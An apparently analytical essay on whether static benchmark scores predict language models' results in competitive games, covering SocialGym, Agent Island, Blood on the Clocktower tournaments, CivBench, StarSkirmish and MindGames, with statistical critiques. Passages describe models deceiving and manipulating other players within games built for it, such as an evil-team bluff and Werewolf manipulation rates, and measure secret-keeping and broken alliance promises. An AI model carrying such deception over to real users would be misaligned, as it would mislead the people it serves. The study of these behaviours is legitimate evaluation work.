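The choice of static benchmark may matter too. ToMBench and FANToM use multiple-choice questions to test theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe. Their scores correlated with the overall game rating at 0.89 and 0.83, compared with 0.79 for MMLU-Pro and 0.75 for GPQA. One would expect this order if social reasoning helps in social games, but ten models are too few to confirm such small differences.

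### How the weakest model won three games

Qwen3-1.7B came last overall but first in Sheriff of Nottingham, Insider and the Minority Game. The records of play from He et al. suggest that ability contributed little to these first places, although the researchers take them as evidence that each game tests a different ability.

In Sheriff of Nottingham, merchants carry bags that may contain contraband, and they can bribe the sheriff not to look inside. Bribes are a strong clue, since 85% of bribed bags contained contraband, compared with 29% of the others. Taking a bribe earned the sheriff slightly more gold than inspecting the bag (3.96 against 3.16 on average). But a smuggler who got through gained about 5 gold relative to the sheriff, and the player with the most gold wins. GPT-5-mini inspected only 20% of bribed bags and accepted the bribe for the rest. Qwen3-1.7B inspected 84% of them,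 which was the better policy, but it also inspected 79% of the other bags, so it seems to have paid little attention to the bribe.

In Insider, the players ask yes-or-no questions to find a secret word. One of them, the Insider, already knows the word and has to steer the group towards it without being noticed. Only 16% of the questions from Qwen3-1.7B's ordinary players got a "yes", compared with 39% to 71% for the other models. Its Insider usually had to say the word, which exposed the Insider's role, and the other players caught the Insider in 76% of the games where somebody found the word. GPT-5-mini's players could find the word together, so a correct guess didn't reveal who the Insider was, and they caught the Insider only 26% of the time.

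The third win, in the Minority Game, means even less because choosing at random is hard to beat there, as it is in rock-paper-scissors. Five players each choose one of two actions, and those who choose the less popular one score.

In bargaining, a capable model can also lose by accepting too many offers of less than half. Two players take turns proposing how to split ten tokens, over ten rounds, and if the other player rejects a split, neither gets anything. The player with more tokens at the end wins. GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of the offers that gave it less than half and won 56% of its games, while GPT-4o accepted 22% of such offers and won 76%. Each of these offers that GPT-5-mini accepted added to its own tokens but added more to its opponent's. If the game were scored by tokens collected, accepting might well have been the right choice.

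### Games without rivals

If opponents caused these mismatches, static scores should predict results better in single-player games. *LMGAME-BENCH* compares eight models' results on 20 static benchmarks with their results in Sokoban, Tetris, 2048, Candy Crush and the courtroom game Ace Attorney. The comparison excludes Super Mario Bros., which is also in the suite, because its scores varied too much between runs.

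Scores on each game tended to correlate with scores on the benchmarks most like it. Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, correlated strongly with maths and coding. Tetris and 2048 correlated with pattern puzzles, Candy Crush with coding, and Ace Attorney, which is mostly reading, with a language test.

The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for individual pairs of games and benchmarks is weak. Five games and 20 benchmarks give 100 correlations. With eight models, chance produces a correlation above 0.74 or below -0.74 about one time in twenty, so about five of the 100 would be that strong even if no game result were related to any benchmark score.

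The study also predicts the game rankings from scores in language, physics, vision, maths and coding. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings is 0.93 for Sokoban and between 0.82 and 0.87 for Tetris, Candy Crush and Ace Attorney. But with only eight models, an ordinary linear fit on five irrelevant predictors would typically reach about 0.85. The weights are all zero or positive, which suggests a more restricted fit that would be less prone to such chance correlations. Even so, only the Sokoban correlation is clearly above 0.85. For 2048 the correlation is 0.25, although its ranking also seemed to follow the puzzle tests.

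The harness mattered at least as much as the choice of benchmark. When vision models played from screenshots alone, 60% of runs beat random play. That rose to 87% when *LMGAME-BENCH* added a harness, software that described the board in text and kept a record of past moves. In Sokoban, five of the eight models scored zero without the harness, and three scored zero with it. Models that all score zero can't be ranked against each other, so a study without the harness would have found weaker correlations for reasons unrelated to planning.

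In another experiment, Qwen2.5-7B trained on a small version of Sokoban until its success rate rose from 11% to 24%. Its score on WebShop, a simulated shopping task, rose from 7% to 19%, and it improved at some block-stacking puzzles. On the school maths test GSM8K it stayed at 89%, and on BIRD, a test of database queries, it fell from 25% to 17.5%. The gains therefore carried over to some other interactive tasks but not to the two static tests. This fits Epoch AI's "contingent" world of separate abilities, although one small model is weak evidence.

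Competition between players doesn't seem to be enough to remove the correlation between game results and static benchmark scores. Results in SocialGym's hidden-role games, which are competitive, correlate with MMLU-Pro scores about as strongly as static benchmarks correlate with each other. The games whose results follow MMLU-Pro least closely are those in which the scoring rule or the other players can reward poor play.

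### A skill that general rankings miss

Shadarevian and colleagues tested whether strategic games have something in common beyond general ability. Their software generates betting games with new rules, so models can't have memorised the solutions. In one of the 50 games, each player holds three cards from a deck of eight and has ten chips. Between two rounds of betting, a player may peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of losing a chip. At the end, a pair of jacks adds to a hand's score and each king reduces it. Two models play each deal twice, swapping seats in between, with no memory of earlier deals.

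The ratings are in chips per game relative to the average model, counting both what a player gains and what its opponent loses. They range from +0.72 for GPT-6 Astra to −2.56 for Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers then built six quite different games and had ten of the models play them: three card games, a board game with hidden information, a repeated market and a contract negotiation. The betting ranking's correlations with the individual new games ranged from 0.66 to 0.88. Its correlation with the six combined was 0.95, compared with 0.72 for LMArena.

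Both game rankings could still agree simply because good models are good at everything. A partial correlation addresses this by measuring how closely two things agree once a third has been held fixed. Call the betting ranking A, the new games B and LMArena C. Then

partial correlation of A and B = (*r*AB − *r*AC × *r*BC) / √((1 − *r*AC²)(1 − *r*BC²))

The top line takes the agreement between A and B and subtracts the part one would expect just because both are related to C. The bottom line rescales what is left so that it can again run from −1 to +1. Over these ten models, LMArena's correlation with the betting ranking is also 0.72, so the sum is

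(0.95 − 0.72 × 0.72) / (1 − 0.72²) = 0.432 / 0.482 = 0.90

The betting ranking predicts the new games almost as well with LMArena held fixed as without. If LMArena explained all the agreement, holding it fixed would reduce the correlation to zero. With the betting ranking held fixed instead, the correlation between LMArena and the new games is only about 0.16, so LMArena adds little once the betting results are known.

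Individual models' ranks also differ between LMArena and the games. Claude Fable 5.1 ranks first on LMArena but sixth in the betting games and fifth of ten in the new games. GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth on LMArena and first in both sets of games.

The 95% interval for the partial correlation excludes zero but is wide, from 0.34 to 1.00. A larger concern is that some of the agreement may reflect how well models cope with the format, because the betting games and the new games run on the same engine and have similar rulebooks. Another is that LMArena scores, which come from visitors' votes, are an imperfect measure of general ability. Controlling for them doesn't control for reasoning or knowledge, and scores on a hard exam might account for more of the agreement. This would be easy to test by adding such an exam to the same data.

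### Where the gaps open up

A game can predict results in other games only if it separates the models, and the betting games differ greatly in how well they do this. Temporal contingency, which is Shadarevian and colleagues' term for how much the best action now depends on what happens later in the deal, mattered most. They estimated it by simulating each possible action with different later moves and hidden cards. The gap between the best and worst models was 1.8 chips in the third of games with the least temporal contingency, 3.0 in the middle third and 5.0 in the top third.

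The gap was 1.7 times as wide on the eight hardest games as on all 50, partly because those games had larger payoffs. After the researchers adjusted for payoff size, it was 1.35 times as wide.

A factor analysis gave a similar result. One factor explained 38% of the variation in how models' results changed from game to game, and games that scored high on it tended to have high temporal contingency (0.73). There was no clear second factor. This analysis first removes each model's average strength, so it describes the games in which good models pull ahead. The 38% therefore isn't comparable with the 50–95% found for exams in the previous section, which reflects the extent to which the same models lead on every exam.

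On easy games, the best models have little left to gain. The researchers worked out perfect play for 27 of the 50 games. The five leading models they tested broke even against it, while the three weakest lost nearly a chip per deal.

SocialGym also shows wider gaps between models in longer games. The standard deviation of the ratings was 26 Elo points in single-round games, 53 in games with a fixed number of rounds, and 89 in games that run until enough players are out. These groups contain different games, so length may not be the cause. A wider spread also doesn't guarantee that the models rank in the same order as they do overall. Of the 28 pairs of models that were clearly separated in the fixed-round games, 12 were in the opposite order to the overall ranking.

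He et al. provide better evidence about conversation because they replayed four games without discussion. In Werewolf, removing discussion barely changed the models' ranking (a correlation of 0.91), but it shrank the gap between the best and worst ratings from 725 points to 232. GPT-5-mini's villagers won 96% of games with discussion and 30% without. Giving the models a private turn to think instead didn't help, and GPT-5-mini's villagers won 22% of those games.

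A model's settings can also affect its result. Shadarevian and colleagues ran four models with high and low limits on how long they could think. All four did better with the higher limit, by 0.06 to 0.53 chips per game, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain was clearly more than chance, and it is based on three games. If an exam and a game test a model at different settings, the settings may explain some of the disagreement between the two results.

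Models also played against fixed computer programs, with and without a description of the program's strategy. The description improved their results by about 0.7 chips per game. With it, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded almost perfectly, while Llama 3.3 70B was about halfway between the worst and best possible responses whether it had the description or not. The leading models were thus good at using information about an opponent. Because each match was a single deal, this ranking doesn't measure whether they could work out the strategy for themselves over many deals, an ability that may be important in long games.

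### Why Squid Game found so little agreement

Chen and colleagues compared Squid Game with three other rankings and found low correlations with all of them. They suggest that static and dynamic abilities may be "two largely orthogonal dimensions", where orthogonal means having a correlation of zero. The only correlation their text reports is 0.37, with LMArena. This is weak, but if all 52 models had LMArena scores, the 95% interval would run from about 0.11 to 0.58, which excludes zero.

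The other two comparisons use the first two levels of the tournament, which each model plays alone. In Red-Green Light, a model works through a long task and has to stop whenever it is interrupted. It then receives a short string, adds up the digits and writes five new digits with the same total. In Sugar Honeycombs, it tidies messy code without breaking it. Chen and colleagues compared Red-Green Light with LiveBench's instruction-following score and Sugar Honeycombs with LiveCodeBench.

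These levels also draw partly on the same benchmarks. The long tasks in Red-Green Light come from LiveBench, and some of the code in Sugar Honeycombs comes from LiveCodeBench. If models rank differently on such closely related material, the game's rules are a more likely reason than a separate "dynamic" ability.

Red-Green Light has 20 rounds, each with a 40% chance of an interruption, and one wrong code eliminates the model. A model that gets each code right 90% of the time would survive eight interruptions, the expected number over 20 rounds, 43% of the time. On average, this level eliminated 34 of the 52 models. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 never passed it in 20 attempts, and neither did the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. About a third of the models finished with a total score of zero, so the tournament can't rank them against one another, although LMArena can.

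For the comparison with LMArena, the researchers added up each model's pass rates for all the levels. A pass rate counts only the runs in which the model reached that level, so one lucky run can raise the total a lot. Gemini 1.5 Flash passed the first level in 7 of 20 runs and the second in only one. In that run it also passed the next two levels, so its pass rate for both was 100%. It averaged 42% over the tournament. Llama 4 Scout passed the first level more often, in 9 runs, but never passed the second, and averaged 7.5%.

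Luck affects results differently at the fifth level, where models cross a bridge by choosing the left or right panel at each of 20 steps. One panel in each pair is safe. The first model to cross can only guess, while later ones can copy the choices that worked, so a model's chances depend heavily on when it crosses.

Any of these features would lower the correlation with LMArena, however closely the underlying abilities are related. The correlation of 0.37 is therefore weak evidence that static benchmarks fail to measure something important about play against opponents.

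### Keeping secrets and promises

The correlations so far concern skill, but SocialGym also includes some of the few direct comparisons between exam scores and conduct. The clearest is about keeping secrets. He and colleagues measured how often each model avoided giving the secret word as its clue in Chameleon and avoided naming the secret location in Spyfall.

These rates correlated only moderately with MMLU-Pro and GPQA (0.34 to 0.51). They correlated much more strongly with FANToM, the theory-of-mind test (0.85 in Chameleon and 0.91 in Spyfall), and with PrivacyLens, which tests whether models recognise that sharing something would be inappropriate (0.76 and 0.65). When another AI model judged secret-keeping in all six hidden-role games, the scores correlated at 0.67 with FANToM and 0.77 with PrivacyLens, but only about 0.1 with the knowledge tests. With ten models, the intervals overlap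 here too, but all three measures showed the same pattern.

A second privacy test, ConfAIde, seemed to contradict it, with correlations of −0.32, 0.09 and −0.56, because of how answers were scored. ConfAIde counts a leak whenever an answer names the person whose secret is at stake, and two Gemma models often did so while explaining how they had protected that person. When the researchers scored only the reply meant for the other character, the correlations became positive (0.37, 0.73 and 0.19).

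The Chameleon measure also leaves out the discussion that follows the clues. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never gave the secret word as a clue, but they said it in the discussion in 70% and 96% of their games, usually while explaining why the other players' clues fitted. This helped the Chameleon, which can still try to guess the word after being caught. It guessed correctly 63% of the time when somebody had said the word and 15% when nobody had. Including the discussion would make the strongest models look far less discreet.

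The rules listed the Chameleon as a participant, but the instructions didn't warn players that it could read their messages. This makes it even harder to tell carelessness from confusion about who is listening, which FANToM tests. Keeping the secret also helps the player's own side, so it is hard to separate from skill.

Promises are a slightly better test, because a model can sometimes gain by breaking one. In *Survivor* and a similar game called Dead Last, models often declare an alliance with another player. He et al. checked whether the model's next vote spared that ally. GPT-5-mini kept 98% of these promises and Gemma3-4B kept 79%, compared with 73% for a model voting at random. Calculated from the published figures, the correlation between promise-keeping and MMLU-Pro is about 0.58, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.89. Some of the rates are rough. Qwen3-1.7B's, for example, is based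 on only 18 declarations.

Even if the correlation is real, it may not mean that models with higher exam scores are more loyal. Some models called on others to vote a player out, then voted for someone else. Weak models that did this tended to vote for players nobody had named, which looks more like confusion than betrayal. Strong models switched to a target another player had proposed when their own call had lost support.

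## Models with nearly equal static scores: do they also tie in games?

Static scores separate strong models from weak ones in most games. A common argument for game tests is that models with similar static scores still perform differently in games. Some must, because no exam predicts game results perfectly. The strength of the argument depends on how often models with nearly the same score differ by more than luck would explain, how large the difference is, and whether the same model comes out ahead in another game.

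### One pair of open models

*Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè, Suglia and colleagues, 2025) compared Meta's Llama-3.3-70B with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, a model of about the same size. The two scored about the same on MMLU and on BBH, a mixed set of hard reasoning problems. But their results differed widely in several dialogue games, including the Image Game, two versions of Wordle (one with a clue and one with a critic who comments on each guess), and Private/Shared. In Private/Shared, a customer fills in a form with the help of a service agent, and after each turn a third agent asks the customer what the service agent already knows.

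The games seemed to draw on abilities that the exams didn't measure. A test of emotional intelligence ranked the models in almost the same order as Private/Shared did (0.98 on Kendall's tau, another rank correlation), but its ranking agreed much less with MMLU's (0.36). Working memory scores also correlated significantly with game scores but not with exam scores.

This is thin evidence for the general claim. The researchers calculated dozens of correlations between tests using only eight open models, so a few high ones could be luck. The models had to answer without reasoning step by step, which may affect exams and games differently. The game scores also combine the quality of play with the share of games a model managed to play, so a model can lose points for formatting errors. The games themselves are short, cooperative word games in which no player gains from another's mistake.

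### Agent Island and Epoch's index

Murphy's Agent Island offers far more pairs of models to compare, since 49 took part, and its players compete against each other. A player who survives the votes by betraying others may face a hostile jury in the final. Only the winner scores, so second place counts the same as seventh, and estimating a model's skill takes many games.

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 differ on static tests, scoring 158.6 and 153.8 on Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index. In the games, GPT-5.5 won 68 of 152, or 45%, when luck alone would give 14%. GPT-5.2 came second. Allowing for the uncertainty in both skill estimates (5.64 and 3.10), Murphy expects GPT-5.5 to win 64% of their head-to-head matches.

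Neither Murphy nor Epoch compares the two rankings, but their published figures allow it. For 20 models with an Epoch score and at least 100 games each, the squared differences in rank add up to 198, so

rho = 1 − 6 × 198 / (20 × 399) = 0.85

with a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.94. That is higher than the median of 0.73 between two benchmarks in Epoch's own collection.

The agreement is weaker among the eight models that score above 153 on the index, with a rho of 0.50 and an interval from −0.32 to 0.89. Their scores have only about a third of the spread of all 20. By the formula for range restriction, that alone would reduce a correlation of 0.85 to about 0.47. These results therefore don't suggest that the index stops predicting game results among the top models.

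A model's developer may also affect how it places in the game. OpenAI's models take the first four places, and GPT-5.2 comes second although it is seventh of the 20 on the index. Jury votes may have contributed to these results, since OpenAI's models tend to vote for finalists from their own developer.

Five models lie between 155.1 and 156.3 on the index, and their skills in Agent Island are:

- GPT-5.3 Codex: 2.86
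- GPT-5.4: 2.52
- Claude Opus 4.7: 2.07
- Claude Opus 4.6: 1.88
- Gemini 3.1 Pro: 1.14

GPT-5.3 Codex would win about 72% of head-to-head matches with Gemini 3.1 Pro (2.86 / 4.00), although it leads by less than one point on the index. It would win 53% against GPT-5.4.

### How many pairs separate

The published intervals are a poor guide to which of these gaps are real. The intervals for GPT-5.5 (3.73 to 7.97) and GPT-5.2 (2.07 to 4.57) overlap, but Murphy's analysis gives a 99.8% probability that GPT-5.5 is the stronger player. Part of each interval's width comes from uncertainty about the scale as a whole, which cancels out in a comparison between two models.

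A rough test avoids this problem. If model A has skill *a* and won *w* games, a share *p* of those it played, the variance of the logarithm of its skill is about 1 / (*w*(1 − *p*)). For two models, the gap in standard errors is then

*z* = ln(*a* / *b*) / √(variance for A + variance for B)

and a *z* above 1.96 is the usual threshold for a real difference. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2, *z* is 2.8, which corresponds to a probability of 99.7%, close to Murphy's figure.

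GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 make a good example, because only 0.3 points separate them on the index. GPT-5.2 won 77 of 249 games and Sonnet 4.6 won 44 of 272. Their skills are 3.10 and 1.42, so

*z* = 0.78 / √(0.019 + 0.027) = 3.6

and the gap is far too large to blame on luck.

Of the 190 pairs among the 20 models, 25 are within one point of each other on the index. Eight of those 25 pairs differ in games by this test, three of them narrowly. If the models in every pair played equally well, we would expect about one pair to differ by chance. Six of the eight involve Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 mini or DeepSeek V3.2, each of which plays worse than its index score suggests. The evidence therefore mostly concerns a few unusual models, and it doesn't show that models with nearly equal scores generally perform differently in games.

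The other 17 pairs haven't been shown to be equal either. If two models have each won about 60 of 260 games, their skill must differ by a factor of 1.5 before the test can detect the difference, and at that factor the stronger model wins 60% of head-to-head matches. The same problem applies to the six leading models in Shadarevian and colleagues' betting games, because their ratings overlapped.

A tie on the index is uncertain too. Epoch's 95% interval for GPT-5.4 runs from 153.7 to 163.8, so a model that appears tied with it may be several points better or worse. Epoch also lists a single score for each model across its reasoning settings, while a tournament usually runs a model at one setting.

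### The same pairs in another game

If the gaps in Agent Island reflect a lasting difference in social skill, they should reappear in other games of persuasion. Blood on the Clocktower is a suitable check. It resembles Werewolf, but players have roles with special powers. Only the evil players know who their teammates are. Everybody votes each day on whom to execute, and each night the Demon, who leads the evil team, kills someone. The good team wins by executing the Demon. Players can receive false information even when nobody is lying, because certain roles interfere with others.

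Clocktower Radio, a public leaderboard, has two models at a time play mirrored eight-player games. Its table has 25 entries, some of them for the same model at different reasoning settings. If we include only models with an Epoch score and use each model's entry with the higher setting, eight pairs fall within the same one-point limit on the index. In four of those pairs, the models' game scores differ, if we count a gap as real when it is larger than the square root of the sum of the two squared margins of error.

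Five near-equal pairs appear in both tournaments. The table shows these and three others, with 95% intervals or margins.

| Pair, with index scores | Skill in Agent Island | Apart? | Rating in Clocktower Radio | Apart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (156.2) and Claude Opus 4.6 (155.6) | 2.52 (1.69–3.60) and 1.88 (1.25–2.78) | no | 1678 ± 55 and 1636 ± 77 | no |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (155.6) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (155.1) | 1.88 (1.25–2.78) and 1.14 (0.72–1.72) | just | 1636 ± 77 and 1700 ± 78 | no |
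| GPT-5.2 (153.8) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (153.4) | 3.10 (2.07–4.57) and 1.42 (0.93–2.10) | yes | 1698 ± 61 and 1626 ± 56 | no |
| GLM-5.1 (150.7) and Gemini 3 Flash (150.7) | 1.69 (1.09–2.55) and 0.44 (0.13–0.96) | yes | 1678 ± 71 and 1561 ± 50 | yes |
| Qwen 3.5 (147.0) and DeepSeek V3.2 (146.6) | 0.83 (0.46–1.35) and 0.56 (0.30–0.93) | no | 1489 ± 92 and 1227 ± 92 | yes |
| GPT-5.4 (156.2) and Claude Opus 4.7 (156.3) | 2.52 (1.69–3.60) and 2.07 (1.38–3.05) | no | – | – |
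| GPT-5.3 Codex (155.9) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (155.1) | 2.86 (1.84–4.21) and 1.14 (0.72–1.72) | yes | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (149.7) and Claude Opus 4.5 (149.6) | 1.82 (1.11–2.76) and 1.64 (1.07–2.37) | no | – | – |

(Gemini 3 Flash played only 55 games of Agent Island, so its pair with GLM-5.1 isn't among the 25.)

In four of the five shared pairs, the same model is ahead in both games. This may reflect a social skill that the index doesn't measure, but that much agreement would happen by chance about one time in five. The most convincing case is GLM-5.1, which is level with Gemini 3 Flash on the index and clearly ahead of it in both tournaments.

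Gemini 3.1 Pro is the exception. It is just behind Opus 4.6 on the index, well behind in Agent Island and slightly ahead in Clocktower. Its standing against GPT-5.5 differs even more between the two games. Murphy's skill estimates imply that GPT-5.5 would beat Gemini 3.1 Pro in 83% of head-to-head matches, yet Clocktower Radio rates the two about level (1678 ± 91 and 1700 ± 78). Persuading a jury and finding a hidden Demon both require talking to other players and judging them, but a large lead in one need not carry over to the other.

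The order is different again in chess. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the top two chess ratings when Google added Werewolf to its Game Arena. Gemini 3 Flash is 34th of 49 in Agent Island. The two rankings cover different sets of models, so the places aren't directly comparable, but a buyer who used chess ratings to choose between models tied on the index would have picked a weak Agent Island player.

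Reasoning settings can matter as much as the choice of model. In Clocktower Radio, GPT-5 mini is rated 1420 at its medium setting and 1232 at its low one. That 188-point gap is larger than most gaps between models with nearly equal static scores. DeepSeek V3.2, whose static score is close to GPT-5 mini's, is clearly behind it at the medium setting but level with it at the low one. More reasoning doesn't always help. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is rated 1429 at low and 1327 at medium, a difference slightly larger than the margins of error can explain.

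### A second Clocktower tournament

*The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes a separate set of 386 Clocktower games. Copies of one model make up the whole good team and copies of another the whole evil team, so no model has to cooperate with a different one. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, leads Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, by about 430 Elo points, which means winning 92% of their games.

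One of Astra's wins as the evil team shows the kind of planning involved. Its Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that receives information about who might be evil. An evil teammate whose power would keep working after death privately suggested that the Demon accuse it. The Demon did, and the good players, all copies of Claude Opus 5.5, executed the teammate early in the game. Later, a good player with the power to learn an executed player's role confirmed that the teammate had been evil. This made the Demon look like an honest Investigator, and the other players trusted it over the following days until evil won.

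Lying is part of the task, so such plays are evidence of skill at deception rather than a tendency to deceive people when not asked to. Patel also finds limits in the models' long-range strategy and reasoning in these games.

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are 0.7 points apart on the Epoch index, but Opus 4.6 should win 70% of their games. In Patel's ranking, Opus 4.6 is 430 points behind Astra, and GPT-5.4 is 580 behind, according to Blanco (2026) in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*. That puts GPT-5.4 about 150 points behind Opus 4.6. Astra's lead over Opus 4.6 isn't a test of near-equals, because Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports an Epoch score of 166 for Astra, about ten points above Opus 4.6.

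In Clocktower Radio, GPT-5.4 is 42 points ahead of Opus 4.6. The two tournaments use the same game and similar teams, but their estimates of this gap differ by about 190 points, roughly twice the margin of error on Clocktower Radio's figure. Blanco gives no margin for Patel's estimate, so noise may still account for part of the disagreement. The settings may explain more, since Clocktower Radio ran GPT-5.4 on its low setting, and opponents and prompts could also matter. Whatever the cause, a single tournament can't establish which of two models with nearly equal static scores is better, even at that one game.

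A combined rating can also hide that two models perform about equally well in one role and very differently in another. Blanco reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic perform almost equally well in evil roles in Patel's tournament. OpenAI's advantage comes from good roles, where its models are more sceptical of isolated evidence.

Results from Werewolf suggest that a gap between models can grow quickly during play. In Foaster's tournament of six-player games, each pair of models played ten matches. GPT-5 won 96.7% of its games, according to The Decoder. It scores 150.0 on Epoch's index, about four points above Gemini 2.5 Pro. That lead is too large to call a tie, but few people would expect it to produce near-total dominance. Playing as a werewolf, GPT-5 manipulated the village at a rate of 93% on both the first and second days, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell from 60% to 44%. The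 gap therefore widened on the second day, as one would expect if lies become harder to maintain.

### Civilization over hundreds of turns

Agent Island and Clocktower last a few rounds or days, while a game of Civilization V lasts hundreds of turns. Players develop an economy, research technologies, conduct diplomacy and fight wars. *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ran 307 eight-player games with seven language models. The models choose the strategy, such as which kind of victory to pursue and how much to favour expansion or attack, and the game's own AI moves the units.

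A game this long produces only one winner, and so very little information about the other seven players. The researchers therefore estimate who is ahead throughout the game:

1. They train a neural network on finished games. For every turn, it takes 23 measures of each player's position, such as technology, culture and military strength relative to the others, and estimates each player's chance of winning.
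2. They average each player's chances over the game, with later turns counting more, and divide by the figure for the strongest player.
3. If the actual winner wasn't the strongest player by this measure, they correct the order to put it first. This happened in 146 of 551 games, including games the built-in AI played against itself.
4. They adjust for the advantages of different civilizations and fit a Bradley–Terry model to the results.

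Given one turn from an eventual winner and one from an eventual loser, the network gives the winner the higher chance of winning 86.5% of the time. The game's own score is higher for the winner 82.5% of the time, but it works poorly for victories other than conquest. Chen and colleagues also tried six other ways of estimating the chances, and the resulting rankings agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.925.

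Each model played with two harnesses. The Simple harness gave it a full report on the state of the game, while in the Briefed harness a weaker model, GPT-OSS-120B, summarised most of the details first. The built-in AI is rated 1500, and no language model was clearly better. A version of the built-in AI with most of its strategy switched off was rated 1339. Good strategy therefore adds only about 160 points over almost none, which limits how far apart the models' ratings can be.

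Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 score almost the same on the Epoch index, at 146.9 and 147.0, and which one ranks higher in CivBench depends on the harness.

| | Simple | Briefed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1497 | 1398 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 1421 | 1496 |

Sonnet 4.5 leads by 76 points with full reports and trails by 98 with summaries. The researchers give no margin of error for these gaps. The two models never played each other, so the comparison relies on their results against shared opponents. Sonnet 4.5 played only 28 games, all against GLM-4.7, GPT-OSS-120B and the built-in AI. Some models' ratings took 50 or 60 games to stabilise, although Sonnet 4.5's Simple rating settled within 20.

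The models' strategies may help explain the swap. Sonnet 4.5 spent 65% of its time pursuing a scientific victory when given full reports and 78% when given summaries. Both versions of a model played in the same game, so the two copies of Sonnet 4.5 often competed for the same goal and reduced each other's chances. Its rating may understate how well it would do as the only copy in the game.

### Writing a player instead of being one

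StarSkirmish tests a related skill, writing programs that play the strategy game StarCraft. Each model has an hour to write its program and can improve it through practice games. The finished programs then play one another and programs written by people. In September, *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) used the same harness for every model and found GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 practically tied for first. In October, *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) ran each model in its developer's harness, generally at the model's highest reasoning setting. Astra was now clearly first, and Opus 5.5 was practically tied for third with Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon.

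The harness and the reasoning setting changed together, so either could have broken the tie. The later results also include a gap between Astra and Fable 5.1, which have similar static scores of 166 and 164 on Epoch's index.

McPheeters found that the best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest opponents. The models had the same hour and the same opponents, but they used them differently. Models have no such choice on a static benchmark, where the questions and their difficulty are fixed in advance. Two models that answer those questions equally well may still differ in how well they decide what to practise.

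## How far the game rankings themselves can be trusted

A model's rank in a game depends partly on how the software treats invalid moves, who else is playing, what counts as success and how much luck remains in the results. So when a model ranks differently in a game and on a static benchmark, the problem may be in the game ranking. Several research teams have checked how much these things matter.

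### Wins from other players' mistakes

MindGames was a competition at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Its 76 teams entered 944 agents, which played 29,571 games. Each agent was a language model plus any prompts, memory or extra training its team had added. The organisers' report, *MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026), includes an audit of what the rankings measured.

The four games were Colonel Blotto and the prisoner's dilemma, which appeared in earlier sections, Codenames, and Secret Mafia. In Codenames, one member of each two-player team gives one-word clues to secret words and the other guesses the words. Secret Mafia is a six-player game similar to Werewolf. The teams that entered the competition could revise their agents during an open stage, then froze them for the final.

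| Game | After an invalid move | Games with a recorded error, open stage | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (3 players, 5 rounds) | the software enters "cooperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Colonel Blotto (2 players, 9 rounds) | a second one in a row loses the match | 16.5% | 8.5% |
| Codenames (2 teams of 2) | an illegal clue loses the game | 85.4% | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia (6 players) | a second invalid vote in a row removes the player | 77.9% | 50.3% |

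Colonel Blotto gives the simplest example of an agent winning through its opponent's errors. In the final stage's division for small models, Team Odyssean's agent forfeited 77 of its 79 matches by making invalid moves. Each forfeit counted as a win for the opponent, however well or badly the opponent had played. Team Corleone's agent received 71 of these wins and won 73 of its 183 matches in all, so it won only two of the 112 matches that both sides played legally. The top three agents made no errors and gained a combined total of only six wins from forfeits, so their ranking does reflect how they played.

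In Secret Mafia an error can decide a game that nobody has really played:

1. Two mafia members face four villagers, and the mafia win as soon as the two sides are equal in number.
2. On the first night the mafia kill a villager, which leaves two against three.
3. In the next day's vote, one villager's agent twice gives an answer that the software can't accept, and the software removes that villager.
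4. The sides are now two against two, so the mafia win without having deceived anyone.

Such failures affect more games when there are six players. If each agent has a 10% chance of failing during a game, 19% of two-player games will contain a failure, but 47% of six-player games will. Agents also have to remember who is still alive, and some tried to protect players who were already dead. Secret Mafia games that ended early because of errors lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a normal game.

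In *MINDGAMES*, the organisers conclude that the small-model ranking in Secret Mafia mostly reflects surviving other agents' errors. The top agent made errors in 4 of its 130 games, but at least one other player made an error in 129 of them. A fatal error by another player ended 61 of the games.

That conclusion fits the bottom of the table better than the top. One low-ranked agent made errors in 111 of its 132 games and won only 14%. But each of the top three had between 43% and 48% of its games ended by another player's fatal error, and the agent in third place made no errors at all. Errors don't explain the order of these three, but they make it less certain because they cut so many games short. These errors also didn't always help the surviving agents, since the player who failed could be a teammate.

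The prisoner's dilemma looks cleanest partly because its software treats an unreadable answer as cooperation instead of ending the match. The agent can still lose out, because an opponent who defects takes 5 points while the agent gets none. Anyone using these logs to study conduct would have to be careful, since some of the recorded cooperation may be failed formatting.

As a rule of thumb, the organisers suggest treating the ranking as a measure of robustness to other players' failures if more than about 30% of games contain errors and the typical failed game ends before half its expected length.

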